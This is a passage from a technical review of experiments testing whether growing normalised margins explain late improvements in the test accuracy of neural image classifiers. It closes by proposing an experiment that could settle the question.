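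Even this weak relationship depended on what differed between the networks. For the inverse margin, $\tau$ was 0.758 when only depth changed and −0.593 when only dropout changed, so in the dropout comparison networks with wider margins tended to have larger gaps. On the house-number dataset SVHN, the correlation between the median margin and the gap was −0.38 over all networks, but only −0.06 after averaging over groups in which only one setting changed. Most of the overall correlation seems to reflect differences in depth.

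These results are weaker evidence about the late rise in test accuracy than they seem, because Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues stopped training each network when its average training loss reached about 0.01. With ten classes, an example with exactly that loss has a smallest score gap between 4.6 and 6.8, so the stopping rule removed much of the variation in raw margins. They chose this rule because training loss alone can predict the gap between training and test accuracy very well when networks train for a fixed number of epochs. In the terminal phase, margins grow because the loss keeps falling, and an experiment that stops at a fixed loss doesn't test the effect of that growth.

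Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to judging measures by their average performance. A theory that always fails when depth changes from four to five is missing something, even if it usually predicts the right direction, and an average can hide that failure. They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of settings and ten random seeds for each, at constant learning rates and without weight decay. For pairs of combinations that differed in one setting, they checked how often each of 24 measures predicted which had the larger generalization gap.

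Every measure, including those based on margins, had at least one pair of combinations for which it was wrong with every seed. Most measures worked well when the size of the training set changed, but all worked poorly when depth or width changed. As in the previous study, training stopped at a loss of 0.01 for every network, so these failures also concern differences between networks.

Dziugaite and colleagues also show how hard small differences are to study. They discarded a comparison if the test set was too small to establish which network was better. Their rule keeps a pair only if

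$$\big(1 - 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}\big)^2 > 0.5,$$

where $m$ is the number of test pictures and $\epsilon$ is half the difference in test error. With 10,000 pictures, the difference must be at least 2 percentage points. Only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width survived the filtering. Most of the late gains in the table by Papyan and colleagues would fail the same test, although the rule is stricter than necessary for two networks tested on the same pictures.

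A competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference, *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, invited entrants to design better measures. The winning entry, by Natekar and Sharma, used the Davies–Bouldin index instead of output margins to compare the spread within classes with the distance between them in a hidden layer. If classes $i$ and $j$ have spreads $s_i$ and $s_j$ and their means lie a distance $d_{ij}$ apart, the index finds the largest value of $(s_i + s_j)/d_{ij}$ for each class $i$ and averages these values over the classes. The entry combined this index with the network's performance on blends of training pictures. Its success favours measures of clustering over output margins, but the competition again compared finished networks.

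### Setting the normalised margin directly

To test whether margins cause good generalisation, an experimenter has to change them deliberately. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) did this in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*. They scaled every input to the same length, rescaled each layer's weights to a fixed norm after every training step, and replaced cross-entropy with the squared distance between the scores and $\alpha$ times the correct label. When this loss reaches zero, the network has exactly the normalised margins that the experimenter chose.

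They first trained five-layer networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. With ordinary weights, they reproduced Bartlett and colleagues' finding that true labels give larger spectrally normalised margins than random labels. They then fixed the norms of the weights and set the target to 1 for the true labels and 100 for the random ones. The network trained on random labels now had the larger normalised margins, but its test accuracy was 10%, compared with 81% for the network trained on true labels.

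In another experiment, they trained pairs of networks with the same architecture, weight norms and target margins. One network in each pair learned 500 correctly labelled digits, and the other learned the same 500 plus 1,000 digits with random labels. Their normalised margins on the 500 shared digits were very similar, but test accuracy was 81% for the networks trained only on correct labels and 35% for the others.

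Normalising the margins therefore does not fully answer the objection about random labels. Unless the 500 shared digits are an unlucky sample, a uniform bound that uses only weight norms and margins must be at least about 65%, the worse network's error rate, for both networks, so it cannot explain why the better network's error rate is only 19%.

Training on random labels is unusual, but Farhang and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on 1,000 digits with ordinary labels. They changed the normalised margin by varying the size of the starting weights, the target, or the target with the weight norms fixed. In all three cases, networks with larger normalised margins were more accurate on new digits, and the three curves of test accuracy against normalised margin nearly coincided. This is the best experimental support for the margin explanation, because the same relationship appeared whichever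 way they changed the margin.

They explain both results with a model of very wide networks. Take all random settings of the weights that give the training examples of a two-class problem a margin of $\gamma$. For a network with $L$ layers and weights of scale $\sigma$, the score of a new picture then follows a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean } \gamma\, C_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{standard deviation } \sigma^L \sqrt{C_2}.$$

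$C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the new picture and the training set, but not on $\gamma$ or $\sigma$. The normalised margin $\gamma/\sigma^L$ sets the strength of the signal relative to the noise. If $|C_1|/\sqrt{C_2} = 1$, a random network disagrees with the average network about 16% of the time when the normalised margin is 1, and 2.3% when it is 2.

The model also predicts that averaging the scores of 100 networks is like using one network with ten times the margin, because averaging $m$ networks divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{m}$. Farhang and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell even digits from odd ones. They found that averaging many networks with small margins gave about the same test accuracy as one network with a large margin.

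In this model, a larger margin makes the network more likely to agree with the average, which helps only where the average is right. On a picture that the average gets wrong, a larger margin makes the mistake more likely. The benefit also shrinks as the margin grows. In the example, raising the normalised margin from 1 to 2 changes many answers, but raising it from 4 to 5 changes almost none. That could explain why late gains in image classifiers are small. However, Farhang and colleagues compared networks with different targets from the start of training, on small datasets and with squared error. They did not change the margins of a network that had already fitted its training set.

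*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) introduces two loss functions that fix every feature and weight vector at length 1, so the network can't lower the loss by lengthening them. Both losses brought networks closer to collapse than cross-entropy did and gave higher accuracy on four benchmarks, including ImageNet. On four of five measures of collapse, they reached cross-entropy's final level in less than 7.5% of the training steps. These results also leave open whether the accuracy gain arises after training error reaches zero. The new losses act from the first step, so the networks may have learned better features before that point.

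### Margins and test error within one run

In *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) tracked several generalization measures past the first epoch with 100% training accuracy. They trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST at a learning rate of 0.01, using either Adam or stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

One measure tested in experiments divides the path norm by the 10th-percentile margin. The path norm is calculated by squaring every weight, feeding the network an input of all ones, and adding up the resulting scores. The sum is then divided by the number of training examples, and the square root is taken. The ratio falls when the margin grows faster than the path norm.

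With stochastic gradient descent, the network fitted its training set at about epoch 27, and the ratio then drifted downwards. With Adam, the network took about 114 epochs to fit the set, and the ratio kept rising afterwards. In a third run, which used Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, the ratio fell steeply at first and rose moderately after training accuracy reached 100%. Test error was similar in all three runs.

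By this measure, normalised margins grew late in training with one optimiser and shrank with the other, Adam. A bound proportional to the ratio would have tightened in the first case and loosened in the second. If growing normalised margins caused the late rise in test accuracy, accuracy should have stayed flat or fallen late in the runs with Adam. Zhang and Louis report no such difference, but they were looking for large changes, and a late gain of a third of a percentage point would be hard to see in their plots.

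The raw margins also fit the margin explanation poorly. With both optimisers, the inverse of the 10th-percentile margin fell quickly early in training and then stayed near its lowest value. Again, the margins may have kept growing too slowly to see. Still, the result resembles Bartlett and colleagues' finding that the distribution of normalised margins stabilised while the weights kept growing.

Zhang and Louis argue that a good measure should stop changing soon after training error reaches zero. That requirement is too strict here, because a network's predictions on new images can keep changing after it has fitted the training images. Their results are stronger evidence against a measure when it moves in opposite directions while test error stays about the same.

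The modular-addition runs in which Barron and colleagues changed the final margin also leave it unclear whether margins predict test accuracy, because the margins were not normalised and accuracy was already close to 100%.

### An experiment that would decide

To test directly whether margins predict test accuracy, an experimenter would train many copies of one image classifier at a constant learning rate and record normalised margins and test accuracy from the first epoch with zero training error onward. The constant rate avoids the jumps that learning-rate cuts cause. The experimenter would also have to choose the rate without looking at final test accuracy, to avoid the selection bias in the original comparison.

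Measuring weight size needs the same care. Zhang and Louis prove that if a network's outputs do not depend on the scale of its weights, two training schedules can produce the same predictions at every step even though the weights grow exponentially under one of them. Batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a layer, makes many image classifiers insensitive to scale in this way. Both large comparisons dealt with this by merging each normalisation step into the weights of the layer before it and measuring the merged weights. The experimenter should also choose the norm before the runs begin.

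A correlation between margins and test accuracy over the epochs of a single run is weak evidence that margins predict accuracy, because both may rise with time, in which case the epoch number would correlate with accuracy too. A better test is whether the runs whose normalised margins grow most between two fixed epochs also gain the most accuracy. To be significant at the 5% level, the correlation across runs must exceed about 0.36 with 30 runs, or about 0.20 with 100.

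Test-set noise will weaken any correlation between margins and test accuracy. Suppose that late training corrects the classification of 120 of 10,000 test pictures and causes errors on 85 others, for a net gain of 0.35 points. If each of these 205 changes were equally likely to go either way, the net change would have a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. Differences of 0.1 points between runs would therefore be mostly noise. Training on half of CIFAR-10 would free another 25,000 pictures for testing and cut the noise almost in half.

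Even a strong correlation could have a common cause, so the experiment also needs an intervention, which the method of Farhang and colleagues could supply. At the first epoch with zero training error, the experimenter would make two copies of the network, fix the weight norms in both and give every training picture a target margin. The experimenter would steadily raise the targets in one copy. The other copy would keep its original targets, but the experimenter would repeatedly reshuffle them within each class, so that training continued while the distribution of normalised margins stayed roughly the same.

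If test accuracy rose only in the copy with rising targets, that would be strong evidence that larger margins cause late improvement. If it rose equally in both copies, the cause would have to be something else during longer training. Recording the spread of the features of unseen pictures in both copies would test one such alternative in the same runs.
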